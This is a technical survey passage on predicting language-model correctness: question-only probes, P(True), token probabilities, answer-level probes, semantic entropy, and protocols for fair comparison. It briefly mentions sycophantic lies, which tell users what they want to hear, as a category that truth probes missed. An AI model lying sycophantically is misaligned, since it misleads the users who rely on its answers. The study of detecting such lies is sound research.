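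Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that hidden states contain a transferable signal that the text embeddings lack. They may be right, but the two kinds of predictor also used different classifiers. Difference of means can't fit complicated patterns, which limits its accuracy on familiar questions but may help it on unfamiliar ones. The boosted trees, the most flexible of the three, were the best on TriviaQA and usually the worst elsewhere. Testing a difference-of-means classifier on the text embeddings would have helped show whether the hidden states or the choice of classifier explained the better transfer.

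Even crude text features can predict success well. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a linear model on TF-IDF features, which count a question's words and give rare words more weight. On programming problems, it reached an AUROC of 0.86 for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, compared with 0.91 for the linear probe on hidden states. For a distilled DeepSeek model, it did slightly better than the probe, with 0.83 against 0.81. The probe led more clearly on math. For the greedy answers of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, for example, the probe reached 0.84 and the TF-IDF model 0.64. Prompt length alone can also predict success better than chance, so Di Cicco removes its linear effect from the hidden states before training a probe.

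Seo and colleagues used a sentence encoder with 22.7 million parameters to predict whether answers from Llama-3-8B, a model more than 300 times its size, were correct. The encoder's AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets. An encoder this small can't store many facts, so it presumably relied on cues such as a question's subject and whether it was a yes-or-no question. The same cues may account for much of the performance of a hidden-state probe with an AUROC of 0.8 on one of these datasets.

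### Asking the model in advance

The simplest method is to ask the model how likely it is to succeed. In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) showed GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each problem, asked for their chance of success as a percentage, and told them not to solve it. The models then answered the same problem in a separate request.

| Problems | GPT-5.4, AUROC | Claude Sonnet 4.6, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
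| Trivia (750) | 0.567 | 0.656 |
| Math (500) | 0.719 | 0.500 |
| Logic puzzles (400) | 0.679 | 0.767 |

The results varied a lot, and neither model was consistently better. Calibration also varied, with an average difference between stated confidence and actual accuracy of 0.07 for Claude on trivia and 0.48 for GPT-5.4 on logic puzzles.

A model that can reason before it replies may solve the problem in its hidden reasoning even when told not to, and the percentage it then gives would no longer be an early prediction. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, therefore set the reasoning budget to zero when they asked models to predict their success on 1,140 Python tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, although most ranked the tasks better than chance. Newer and larger models were generally no better at ranking, except within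 the Claude family.

Barkan and colleagues also tested what overconfidence costs. They offered models a series of nine contracts, each paying a dollar if the model solved a task and costing it a dollar if it failed, and chose tasks so that the model could solve about half. Perfect predictions would have earned an average of 50 cents per contract offered. GPT-4.1 kept overestimating its chances and roughly broke even. Claude Sonnet 3.5 made a profit by accepting fewer contracts after seeing its own failures, although it did not get better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones.

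Overconfidence is still a problem for more recent models. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. Its average estimate was 61.7%, but it settled 10.3%. The Brier score was 0.351, while a constant prediction of 10.3% would have scored about 0.09. Part of the error probably comes from the selection, since choosing problems with high estimates tends to favor those whose estimates are most inflated. The estimates did carry some information: a problem the model settled had, more often than not, a higher estimate than one it didn't.

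Training can also teach a model to state better estimates. *CALIBER* (2026) argues that confidence stated before the model reasons should be trained to match the question's success rate, because no particular answer exists yet. Kadavath and colleagues used the same target, which they obtained by copying questions. They also tried training a model to write its confidence as a percentage, hoping that it would adapt to new tasks from a few examples in the prompt. Early experiments showed no major gains, so they chose the output head.

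When hidden states are available, a probe usually does better than asking the model for its confidence. Kale (2026) tested five open models in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* and found that the best probe's AUROC was higher than that of the model's stated confidence by 0.11 on factual questions, 0.09 on logic and 0.05 on math. The probe read the hidden state at the end of the prompt that asked for a confidence estimate, so both methods had the same input.

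### Learning from an answer-level predictor

In the same study, Kale also trained an answer-level probe on hidden states from after the answer, then trained a question-only predictor to reproduce the probe's scores instead of the correctness labels. If t is the probe's score for a training question and ĉ is the predictor's output, training the predictor minimizes the sum of (ĉ − t)² over the training questions.

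This raised the question-only AUROC, averaged over the five models, from 0.696 to 0.731 on factual questions, from 0.628 to 0.696 on logic, and from 0.634 to 0.652 on math. One plausible reason is that a score between 0 and 1 is more informative than a greedy label.

Kale also reports that predictors trained on 25 examples had lower calibration error than ordinary question-only probes trained on 25, and concludes that the method needs very little data. But the method still needs many labeled answers, because the answer-level probe that supplied the scores was trained on the full training set.

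### Poor calibration on new tasks

Question-only predictors often still rank questions usefully on a new task, but their probabilities become badly wrong. The P(IK) classifier trained only on trivia gave low scores to nearly all LAMBADA questions. Its Brier score there was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 0.5. It ranked arithmetic questions well, with an AUROC of 0.928, but its Brier score was 0.194, and training on arithmetic cut that to 0.042. Varied training data does not fully fix the problem. On GSM8K, the classifier trained on trivia was mostly underconfident, and the one trained on four tasks was overconfident.

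Fixed thresholds fail for the same reason. For Ministral 8B, the difference-of-means probe trained on trivia had an AUROC of 0.840 on the cities questions. But when Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used it with a threshold chosen on trivia to predict which of those questions the model would answer correctly, its accuracy was 0.500. A probe and threshold fitted to cities questions had an accuracy of 0.774. The cities questions are similar to one another and different from general trivia, so their hidden states probably shift together, which moves all the scores up or down without changing their order much. If so, a modest number of labeled questions from the new task would be enough to reset the threshold or refit the two numbers in Platt scaling.

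Recalibration can't help when a predictor ranks questions badly. On ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, Llama-3-8B answers nearly everything correctly in some subject areas and almost nothing in others. Seo and colleagues trained a small neural network on the model's hidden states and got an AUROC of 0.888 when the training and test questions covered the same subjects. The AUROC fell to 0.703 when they had no subjects in common. The sentence encoder's fell from 0.826 to 0.576, so most of what it had learned depended on subject matter.

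Seo and colleagues got better results on the unfamiliar subjects from a signal with less to learn. They told the model to answer in one word and averaged its highest probabilities for the first token, which are available before it writes anything. This average had an AUROC of 0.731, higher than the neural network's, and combining the two gave 0.761. Kale's predictors trained on answer-level scores also transferred between datasets of the same type, such as two sets of factual questions, but did much worse between types, such as from factual questions to math. Collecting new labels for a new type of task is therefore safer than reusing an old predictor.

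### Scores that reflect general difficulty

A question-only score may mostly measure how hard a question is for language models in general, not for the particular model. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, trained on different data. On trivia questions that only A answered correctly, the average P(IK) was 0.463 for A and 0.409 for B. On those that only B answered correctly, it was 0.477 for B and 0.408 for A. Each classifier therefore gave higher scores to the questions its own model could answer, but the gap was only about six percentage points. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes to predict one model's correctness from another model's hidden states. On complete test sets, these usually did about as well as probes on the model's own hidden states. The models were both right or both wrong on about 80%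 of factual questions and 75% of math questions, so a probe can do well by detecting difficulty that the models share. On factual questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, a model's own hidden states gave an AUROC 0.015 to 0.034 higher than the best alternative. On math questions of this kind, they gave no consistent advantage. This is a minor problem for a system that only has to flag one model's errors, since a question that is hard for every model is hard for that one too. It is more serious for a system that sends low-scoring questions to a second model, because the second model will tend to fail on the same ones.

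## Building a predictor that sees the answer

An answer-level predictor can use the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote, the model's own judgment of the answer, hidden states from the answer, or other answers the model gives to the same question. Token probabilities take little extra computation because the model produces them as it writes the answer, while comparing answers takes much more because it usually means generating about ten of them.

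### Token probabilities

For an answer y of n tokens to a question x, adding up the logarithms of the tokens' probabilities gives the log-probability of the whole answer:

log p(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Nearly every extra token lowers the sum, so long answers look less reliable than short ones. Kadavath and colleagues averaged over tokens instead, because harder programming problems need longer programs, so a sum would partly measure length. But an average can hide a low probability on the one token that matters. Suppose a model writes "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford", with a probability of 0.98 for each of the first five words and 0.30 for "Hartford". The average is 0.87, although the model was far from certain of the city. Taking the lowest probability in the answer instead gives 0.30.

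Orgad and colleagues compared several such scores, some based on logits, the raw token scores that a model converts into probabilities. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA, the average logit over the response had an AUROC of 0.66, and the lowest logit had 0.74. Taking the lowest logit from only the exact answer tokens raised its AUROC to 0.79.

A score like this can match a trained probe. With the base version of Mistral-7B on TriviaQA, the lowest probability among the exact answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.85, against 0.84 for a probe on the last of those tokens. But on Winobias, where the model must work out which of two people a pronoun refers to, the score's AUROC was 0.58 and the probe's was 0.89. The best way of combining tokens also changed from task to task. When the same model judged whether one sentence follows from another, the average logit of the exact answer tokens had an AUROC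 of 0.93 and the average probability 0.02, so the probability ranked almost every pair of right and wrong answers in the wrong order. These scores need no training, but testing several of them on labeled examples before relying on one is still worthwhile.

An answer's probability also depends on its wording. A model that always answers Hartford may split its probability among "Hartford", "It's Hartford" and other phrasings, so that each looks unlikely. Conversely, the model may give high probability to every token of a falsehood that is common in the training data.

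### Asking the model to check its answer

P(True) uses the model as its own grader. In the format of Kadavath and colleagues, the prompt gives the question and the proposed answer, asks whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False, and stops just before the letter. The predictor takes the model's probabilities for the two options as the next token, so the model doesn't have to write anything. If ℓ_T and ℓ_F are the logits for true and false, one way to get a single number is

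P(True) = σ(ℓ_T − ℓ_F)

which ignores any probability the model gives to other tokens. The cost is one more pass over the question and answer, which is much faster than writing an answer of the same length.

Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated for Kadavath and colleagues' models and usually close to 50%. Adding 20 examples improved calibration more than AUROC. Models also seem to be unusually bad at grading their own answers. Models of every size separated right answers from wrong ones more accurately when the answers came from a smaller model, perhaps because a model's own wrong answers are necessarily ones it rates as plausible.

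Kadavath and colleagues got better results by sampling five answers from the model, listing them all in the prompt, and asking the model to judge one. In their example, the question is who was the third US president, and the list contains Thomas Jefferson twice and three other presidents once each. The model has to judge "James Monroe", and the repetition of Jefferson is a clue that Monroe is wrong. The improvement was considerable on tasks with short answers and smaller on programming and math word problems, where the model writes out a full solution. The method also requires generating five answers instead of one, which removes much of P(True)'s advantage in compute.

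On some tasks, P(True) predicts errors no better than guessing. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, Orgad and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.45 on Winobias and 0.48 on math problems.

### Self-checks against plain likelihood

Since token probabilities are already available, a self-check is only worth its extra pass if it beats them. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) tested this on multiple-choice questions with five open models of roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each model's answer was the option with the highest log-probability, either summed or averaged over the option's tokens, rather than text the model wrote. Converting the options' scores into probabilities that add up to 1 gave a confidence for the chosen option. The self-check was P(True) for the option with the highest average log-probability.

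The two datasets were ARC-Challenge, which contains difficult questions that require knowledge and reasoning, and TruthfulQA, whose questions target common misconceptions. The table gives AUROCs for the default wording of the self-check.

| Model | ARC, average | ARC, self-check | ARC, sum | TruthfulQA, average | TruthfulQA, self-check | TruthfulQA, sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 0.555 | 0.886 | 0.753 | 0.593 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
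| Qwen-1.5B | 0.557 | 0.765 | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.548 | 0.634 |
| Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.759 | 0.693 | 0.590 | 0.608 | 0.659 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.511 | 0.463 | 0.533 | 0.614 | 0.494 | 0.578 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.484 | 0.525 | 0.537 | 0.562 | 0.363 | 0.503 |

On ARC, the self-check beat the average log-probability by more than 0.2 for three models, but the average was hardly better than guessing there. The summed log-probability was a much stronger baseline. The self-check still beat it for the same three models on ARC, but did worse than it for all five models on TruthfulQA. Phalod suggests that a model may detect a weak chain of reasoning yet miss a fluent false statement. The results fit this explanation, though the two datasets differ in other ways too.

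The comparison with the sum isn't quite fair, because the sum often picks a different option and Phalod scored the sum on the options it picked. For Phi-2 on ARC, the self-check had the higher AUROC, but if a system answered only the 80% of questions with the highest confidence, 38.7% of its answers would be wrong with the self-check and 32.7% with the sum. This is probably because summing picks the right option more often.

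DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B and TinyLlama answered only about 28% of the ARC questions correctly, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A model that can't answer a question is unlikely to be good at checking the answer. The DeepSeek model is also built to reason at length before it answers, which this setup didn't allow, so its poor result is weak evidence of how reasoning models perform in normal use.

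The wording of the self-check mattered on TruthfulQA, where asking Qwen-1.5B to audit the answer raised its AUROC from 0.548 to 0.620. On ARC, the AUROCs for the two wordings never differed by more than 0.026. A self-check therefore looks most worthwhile for a fairly capable model on reasoning questions, and least worthwhile where errors come from widespread misconceptions. Phalod didn't test answers the model writes freely, and the comparison could differ there.

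### Probes on the answer

Training an answer-level probe follows the same steps as training a question-only probe. The main new decision is which token of the answer to use.

The last token is the simplest choice, since every response has one and it comes after everything else. It works well when the response is just the answer. In a longer response, the hidden state at the end may mostly reflect the closing remarks and whatever punctuation comes next. Averaging the hidden states of all the tokens avoids relying on one position, but it dilutes the important tokens. A two-token answer in a 100-token response contributes 2% of the average.

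Orgad and colleagues instead use the exact answer tokens, which improved their probes on most tasks. Of the positions they tried around the exact answer, its last token and the one after it worked best. When a task had a fixed set of possible answers, they used simple text rules to find the answer in the response. For open questions, they first searched the response for the known correct answer. If it wasn't there, they asked Mistral-7B-Instruct to copy out the part of the response that answers the question, and checked that the copied text appeared in the response. They tried up to five times and dropped the question if every attempt failed.

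A deployed system doesn't have the correct answer to search for, so it would need a model to extract every answer. This seems feasible for short factual questions, since four models extracted the exact answers from their own output 95% to 99% of the time in a trial on 1,000 TriviaQA responses. Searching for the correct answer may also have affected the results. The correct answers were mostly located by text search and the wrong ones by a language model. If the language model tends to copy a slightly longer or shorter span, the choice of token is itself correlated with the label. Orgad and colleagues don't report testing for this.

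Extraction means running a language model over the question and response to generate a few tokens, perhaps more than once. This adds little compute when the response is several hundred tokens long, but it can take more compute than the original answer when the response is one sentence. The probe uses almost no compute in comparison. Orgad and colleagues suggest training a small dedicated model to do the extraction. An essay or a summary may contain dozens of claims, so it has no single exact answer to extract.

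### How well answer-level probes transfer

Orgad and colleagues also trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. Most AUROCs were above 0.5, but this is weak evidence for a general signal of correctness, because the probes rarely beat the lowest logit among the exact answer tokens, which needs no training. The test also favored the probes by using the layer and token that worked best on the test dataset and by counting a probe that ranked answers in reverse as a success.

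The exceptions were datasets that require similar skills. Probes transferred among three sets of questions about facts, and among three that test common-sense reasoning. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several skill-specific signals of correctness and no universal one. They couldn't explain some results, such as why probes transferred differently from trivia to math than from math to trivia.

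Later work suggests that probes don't always transfer well to new data, even when the task is the same. *Grounding Probes* (2026) trained probes on one collection of hallucinations and tested them on another, using hidden states from a second model that reads the finished text. For question answering, the AUROC was between 0.837 and 0.943 on the new collection. For summaries it was only between 0.643 and 0.704, a drop of 0.10 to 0.17, although the training collection also included summaries.

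A probe can also score well on familiar data and fail completely on other data. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple factual statements were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onward. But between layers 4 and 10, their AUROC on negated statements was about 0, so they systematically took true ones for false. Probes from the middle layers handled both kinds. Someone who chose a layer by testing only on the original kind of statement would have missed the failure on negated ones.

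More varied training data seems to help. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes on Llama-3.3-70B transferred well among five types of truth but failed to detect sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. Probes trained on all the types together did well on every one. This is only indirect evidence about error prediction, because the study tested truth and lying in general, not ordinary mistakes in a model's answers.

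Bhandari and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, changed the labels instead. They added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to predict whether that word was accurate. If the correct answer is "Hartford", then "Hartford" followed by "True" and "New Haven" followed by "False" are both labeled 1, and the other two combinations are labeled 0. Because all four combinations appear equally often, nothing about the question or answer alone, such as its length, can predict the label. They trained a small neural network this way on TriviaQA and compared it with one trained on ordinary correctness labels at the end of the answer.

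| Model | Test questions | AUROC, ordinary labels | AUROC, True/False labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | TriviaQA | 0.769 | 0.759 |
| | HaluEval | 0.654 | 0.745 |
| | PopQA | 0.541 | 0.653 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | TriviaQA | 0.752 | 0.687 |
| | HaluEval | 0.694 | 0.710 |
| | PopQA | 0.642 | 0.678 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | TriviaQA | 0.615 | 0.732 |
| | HaluEval | 0.607 | 0.678 |
| | PopQA | 0.585 | 0.573 |

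The new labels did better in five of the six tests on unfamiliar datasets. Bhandari and colleagues attribute this to the removal of shortcuts, but the labels don't fully remove them. If short answers are usually right, "True" after a short answer is usually accurate, and a neural network can learn that combination. The two probes also used hidden states from different tokens, which could explain part of the difference. The improvement looks useful whatever its cause. But all three datasets consist of factual questions, so the improvement doesn't contradict the finding that probes transfer only between similar skills.

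### Agreement among samples

A model that gives a different answer every time is probably guessing. Semantic entropy scores this by measuring how widely the sampled answers are spread over different meanings. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) samples ten answers to each question and clusters those with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if a language model judges that each implies the other in the context of the question. The software compares each new answer with one member of every existing cluster, checking each direction separately, so ten answers need 18 judgments if they all agree and up to 90 if they all differ.

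If C₁, C₂, … are the clusters, the semantic entropy of question x is

SE(x) = −Σᵢ P(Cᵢ | x) log P(Cᵢ | x)

P(Cᵢ | x) is the probability that an answer has meaning Cᵢ. The standard version estimates it from the token probabilities of the samples. A simpler version uses the share of samples in each cluster. It works about as well and doesn't need token probabilities.

Suppose a model answers the Connecticut question ten times:

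| Meaning | Wordings | Samples | Share P | −P log P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hartford | "Hartford" (3), "It's Hartford" (2), "The capital is Hartford" (1) | 6 | 0.6 | 0.306 |
| New Haven | "New Haven" (2), "It's New Haven" (1) | 3 | 0.3 | 0.361 |
| Bridgeport | "Bridgeport" (1) | 1 | 0.1 | 0.230 |

With natural logarithms, the semantic entropy is about 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing and log 10 ≈ 2.30 if all ten meant different things. Treating the six wordings as six different answers would give 1.70, which greatly overstates how much the answers disagree.

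Semantic entropy is hard to classify as early or late prediction. It needs several complete answers, but it gives the question one score, whichever answer the user receives. "Hartford" and "New Haven" both get 0.90, so semantic entropy has the same limit as any other question-level score when a system samples its answers. The entropy would also be the same if the model had answered New Haven six times and Hartford three times. The share of samples that agree with the delivered answer takes the same amount of computation and distinguishes the two answers, with 0.6 for Hartford and 0.3 for New Haven.

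Farquhar and colleagues tested how well semantic entropy predicts whether a separate answer, sampled at low temperature, is correct. Across six models and five datasets, its average AUROC was 0.790. P(True) reached 0.698, even though its prompt included the sampled answers and up to 20 solved examples. Entropy without clustering reached 0.691. A probe modeled on P(IK) reached 0.687, but it was trained on only 400 questions per dataset, so it is a fairly weak baseline.

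The method depends on sensible clustering. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes replied "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The clustering treated these compatible answers as different meanings, so the question got a high entropy. Kadavath and colleagues found that entropy over exact wordings became a worse predictor on programming problems as models got larger, because larger models wrote many different correct programs. Clustering by meaning would help in principle, but deciding whether two programs do the same thing is much harder than comparing two city names.

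Long texts take more work to check. For biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues split each text into factual claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to every question, so the number of generations grows with the number of claims.

### Errors the model repeats

If a model wrongly answers "New Haven" ten times out of ten, the semantic entropy is zero, just as it would be for a correct answer repeated ten times. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not address systematic errors of this kind. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied how common these errors are and how well other methods detect them. They call an error self-consistent if the greedy answer is wrong and 15 further samples all have the same meaning. They sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which produces less variety than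 the usual 1, so some of these errors might not have counted as self-consistent at the higher temperature.

Tan and colleagues tested nine Qwen and Llama models on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a growing share of the remaining errors as models improve. The largest model tested had 72 billion parameters, and the study didn't include the much stronger models now available.

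For each model and dataset, they then built two test sets with equal numbers of errors. One contained only self-consistent errors and the other only inconsistent ones. The table gives AUROCs averaged over four models and two datasets.

| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probabilities | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
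| Probe on the last answer token | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| The same probe combined with one on a second model | 0.94 | 0.86 |

Semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent errors and between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The second range follows almost directly from the definition, since none of the errors in that test set vary across samples, while some of the correct answers do. The other methods all did worse on self-consistent errors too, but the probe lost only about 0.10 and still ranked most pairs correctly. It appears to detect something about these errors that repeated sampling can't reveal.

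The combined probe in the last row also uses a second language model, which reads the question and the first model's answer. A separate probe scores the second model's hidden state, and the final score is a weighted average of the two probes' scores. Tan and colleagues tried this because different models seldom share self-consistent errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

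A bigger second model helped more. For answers by Qwen2.5-7B to science questions, the original probe had an AUROC of 0.825 on self-consistent errors. Adding a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised this to 0.845, and adding a 70-billion-parameter one instead raised it to 0.879. With Qwen2.5-72B as the second model, the best results came from giving no weight to the original model's hidden states. The method then amounts to having a stronger model grade the answer, and a system that can run the stronger model might do better to have it answer the question.

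### Predicting semantic entropy from one hidden state

Generating ten answers per question takes too much compute for many systems. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) sample only during training. For each training question, they save a hidden state, sample ten answers and compute the semantic entropy. They split the questions into high- and low-entropy groups, choosing the threshold that makes the values within each group as similar as possible, and train a logistic regression to predict the group from the hidden state. The training questions don't need known answers, because the labels come from the model's own samples.

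A probe can use the hidden state from the end of the answer or, to predict from the question alone, from the last prompt token. At the end of a short answer, probes predicted whether semantic entropy was high or low with AUROCs between about 0.7 and 0.95, and the question-only probes did only slightly worse. One of the highest results, on a set of biomedical questions, probably came from recognizing yes-or-no questions, whose answers have few possible meanings. But the probes also responded to real changes in what the model could answer. When Kossen and colleagues added a passage containing the answer to each trivia question, Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50, and the probe's scores fell too, although it had not been trained on such passages.

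The probe treats high entropy as a sign that the answer is wrong. It predicted errors about as well as a probe trained on correctness labels on the kinds of questions used in training, and better on unfamiliar datasets for every model. The table shows how much higher its average AUROC was, in points of 0.01, using hidden states from the end of the answer.

| Model | Length of answer | Advantage on unfamiliar datasets |
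|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Short | 10.5 |
| Phi-3-3.8B | Short | 9.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | Short | 7.7 |
| Llama-2-70B | Short | 7.9 |
| Llama-2-70B | One sentence | 2.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | One sentence | 6.2 |

Kossen and colleagues suggest that a probe trained on correctness may learn which subjects the model is good at in one dataset, which doesn't help on another. They suggest that uncertainty is a property of the model itself and so looks similar across datasets. All four of their datasets contained questions with short factual answers, so the results don't show that the probes would transfer to math or programming.

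The probes remained less accurate than methods that sample ten answers for every question. Like semantic entropy, they also miss errors that the model always repeats. Even a probe that predicted the entropy perfectly would give these errors a low score, so more training data of the same kind wouldn't help. There is therefore little reason to prefer an entropy probe for a system that has correctness labels for its own kind of questions, but one is worth trying if the system has no labels or receives unpredictable questions.

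### What each method needs

The table counts the delivered answer as one generation and leaves out the work of training.

| Method | What it uses | Generations per question | Other work per question | Correctness labels for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Probabilities of the answer's tokens | 1 | Almost none | No |
| P(True) | Question and answer | 1 | One more pass through the model | No, though solved examples help |
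| P(True) with other samples | Question, answer and other sampled answers | 5 to 11 | One pass over a longer prompt | No, though solved examples help |
| Probe on the last answer token, or on the average | Hidden states from the answer | 1 | Almost none | Yes |
| Probe on the exact answer tokens | Hidden state where the answer is stated | 1 | A model finds the answer in the response | Yes |
| Probe combined with a second model | Hidden states of two models | 1 | The second model reads the question and answer | Yes |
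| Semantic entropy | Meanings of sampled answers, but not which one the user receives | 10, or 11 with a separate delivered answer | 18 to 90 comparisons of meaning for ten samples | No |
| Semantic entropy probe, end of answer | Hidden state from the answer | 1 | Almost none | No |
| Semantic entropy probe, last prompt token | Hidden state from the question | 0 | Almost none | No |

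## Setting up a fair comparison

An AUROC depends on the model, the questions, the labels and the training data, as well as on when the prediction happens. So although both kinds of predictor have many published AUROCs, taking one of each and subtracting usually gives a meaningless estimate of the accuracy gap.

### Two misleading comparisons

On TriviaQA, the P(IK) classifier that Kadavath and colleagues trained, which predicts before the model answers, has an AUROC of 0.864. The exact-answer probe that Orgad and colleagues trained, which sees the answer, has 0.85. The two setups have little in common besides the dataset, so this difference doesn't show that seeing the answer makes prediction worse.

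| | P(IK) classifier (2022) | Exact-answer probe (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Model that answers | Anthropic model, 52 billion parameters | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
| Answers | 30 samples per question, after ten worked examples | One greedy response of any length |
| Positive case | A question with more than half its samples correct | A correct response |
| Predictor | The whole model, retrained | Logistic regression on one hidden state |

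The difference in labels is enough to make the scores incomparable, since a question that the model gets right in 60% of samples counts as a positive case for P(IK). When Orgad and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the last prompt token, with the same model and dataset, its AUROC was 0.76. Waiting for the answer therefore raises AUROC by 0.09 in their setup, while subtracting across the two papers gives a change of −0.014.

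A comparison within one paper can also mislead. Mahaut and colleagues tested P(True) and P(IK) on eight open models, and their best probe scored about 0.1 lower on P(IK). For P(True), they used facts from Wikipedia in the T-REx dataset and made a false version of each by replacing its object with another of the same type, as in "Victor Hugo was born in China". These statements weren't the model's own answers, and many of the false ones may be mistakes it would never make. For P(IK), they used PopQA, a set of questions about people and things of varying popularity, and predicted whether the model's greedy answer would be correct. The P(True) probes also had more training examples, about 54,000 compared with about 11,000 for P(IK).

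A further problem is that Mahaut and colleagues report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which, unlike AUROC, depends on how common correct cases are. Precision is the share of accepted cases that are correct, recall is the share of correct cases that the predictor accepts, and AUPRC averages precision over all levels of recall. Suppose a predictor accepts 80% of correct cases and 20% of incorrect ones. If half of all cases are correct, its precision is 0.40/(0.40 + 0.10) = 0.8. If only a fifth are correct, its precision is 0.16/(0.16 + 0.16) = 0.5.

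Half the T-REx statements were true, but the models answered only about 11% to 27% of the PopQA questions correctly. This gap could explain most of the difference. If the scores of correct and incorrect cases follow bell curves of equal width and the AUROC is 0.96, the AUPRC is about 0.96 when half the cases are correct and about 0.88 when a fifth are. Mahaut and colleagues suggest that P(IK) may be harder because the predictor sees only the question, or because a model sometimes answers correctly by chance. Both are plausible, but this comparison can't test them.

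### A protocol for measuring the gap

The first step is to generate and grade the answers once, so that both predictors are tested on the same cases and labels. If the system samples several answers per question, the AUROC should be computed over individual answers, since those are what users receive.

The next step is to split the data by question, so that all the answers to one question are in the same training, validation or test set. Splitting answers at random is especially misleading for a question-only probe, because its input, the hidden state at the last prompt token, is identical for every answer to a question. Some test inputs would therefore also be in the training set. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, reports making a similar mistake in earlier work, where splitting related rows at random inflated the results.

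Both predictors should use the same kind of classifier and the same number of training questions. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) did this in *Generalized Correctness Models*, where they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to predict whether another model's responses are correct. One version saw only the question, another also saw the letter of the chosen option, and a third saw the full response. All three used the same training settings, with close to 10,000 examples per dataset. The second version helps separate the value of knowing which answer the model gave from the value of seeing the response's wording and reasoning.

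The model used as the predictor also matters. Xiao and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B could both see Llama's responses, Qwen predicted their correctness better than Llama did. When neither could see the responses, they did about equally well. Xiao and colleagues attribute Qwen's advantage to its greater knowledge, since it answers 83.5% of the benchmark's questions correctly and Llama answers 78.3%. A more knowledgeable model can partly work out the answer itself and compare it with the response. If an answer-level predictor uses a stronger model than the question-only predictor does, part of its lead comes from the stronger model rather than from waiting for the answer.

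For probes, the researcher should use validation questions to choose the layer separately for each token position. A layer that works well at the end of an answer may work poorly at the end of the prompt, so using one layer for both can lower the early probe's accuracy. Choosing layers and tokens on the test questions would favor the late probe, because there are many answer tokens to try and usually only a few prompt tokens.

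The last step is to compute a confidence interval for the difference between the two AUROCs. A paired bootstrap draws as many questions as the test set contains, with replacement, and keeps all the answers to each. It computes both AUROCs on this resample, subtracts one from the other, and repeats this a few thousand times. The interval covers the middle 95% of the differences.

Pairing matters because an unusually hard resample tends to lower both scores. If SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two AUROCs and ρ is the correlation between them, then

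SE(gap) = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2ρ · SE₁ · SE₂)

Suppose the two scores each have a standard error of 0.018 and their correlation ρ is 0.8. The 95% interval on the gap is about ±0.022, so a gap of 0.04 is clearly above zero. Treating the scores as independent would give ±0.050, and the same gap would seem consistent with chance.

An interval that barely excludes zero is still weak evidence, because the bootstrap usually doesn't account for randomness in training. In one of Kirin's tests, the benefit of adding hidden states to a simpler predictor ranged from 0.052 to 0.064, depending only on how the software broke ties when it assigned questions to cross-validation folds. The interval excluded zero in 16 of 31 runs.

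### Shortcuts in the question

A question-only predictor can do well by detecting a simple property of the prompt, such as its length. Di Cicco measured this effect on 444 programming tasks from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that checks code by running it. The model's first attempt passed the tests on 40.1% of tasks. A logistic regression that used only the number of tokens in the prompt predicted these passes with an AUROC of 0.657, while a linear probe on the last prompt token reached 0.881.

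To find out how much of the probe's performance came from length, Di Cicco fitted a straight line to each of the 2,560 entries of the hidden state:

hⱼ = aⱼ + bⱼL + rⱼ

Here hⱼ is the jth entry of the hidden state, L is the prompt length, and rⱼ is the residual. Di Cicco estimated aⱼ and bⱼ on the training tasks, subtracted aⱼ + bⱼL from the jth entry of every hidden state, and trained a new probe on the residuals. Its AUROC was 0.842. Removing the linear effect of length lowered the score by only 0.039.

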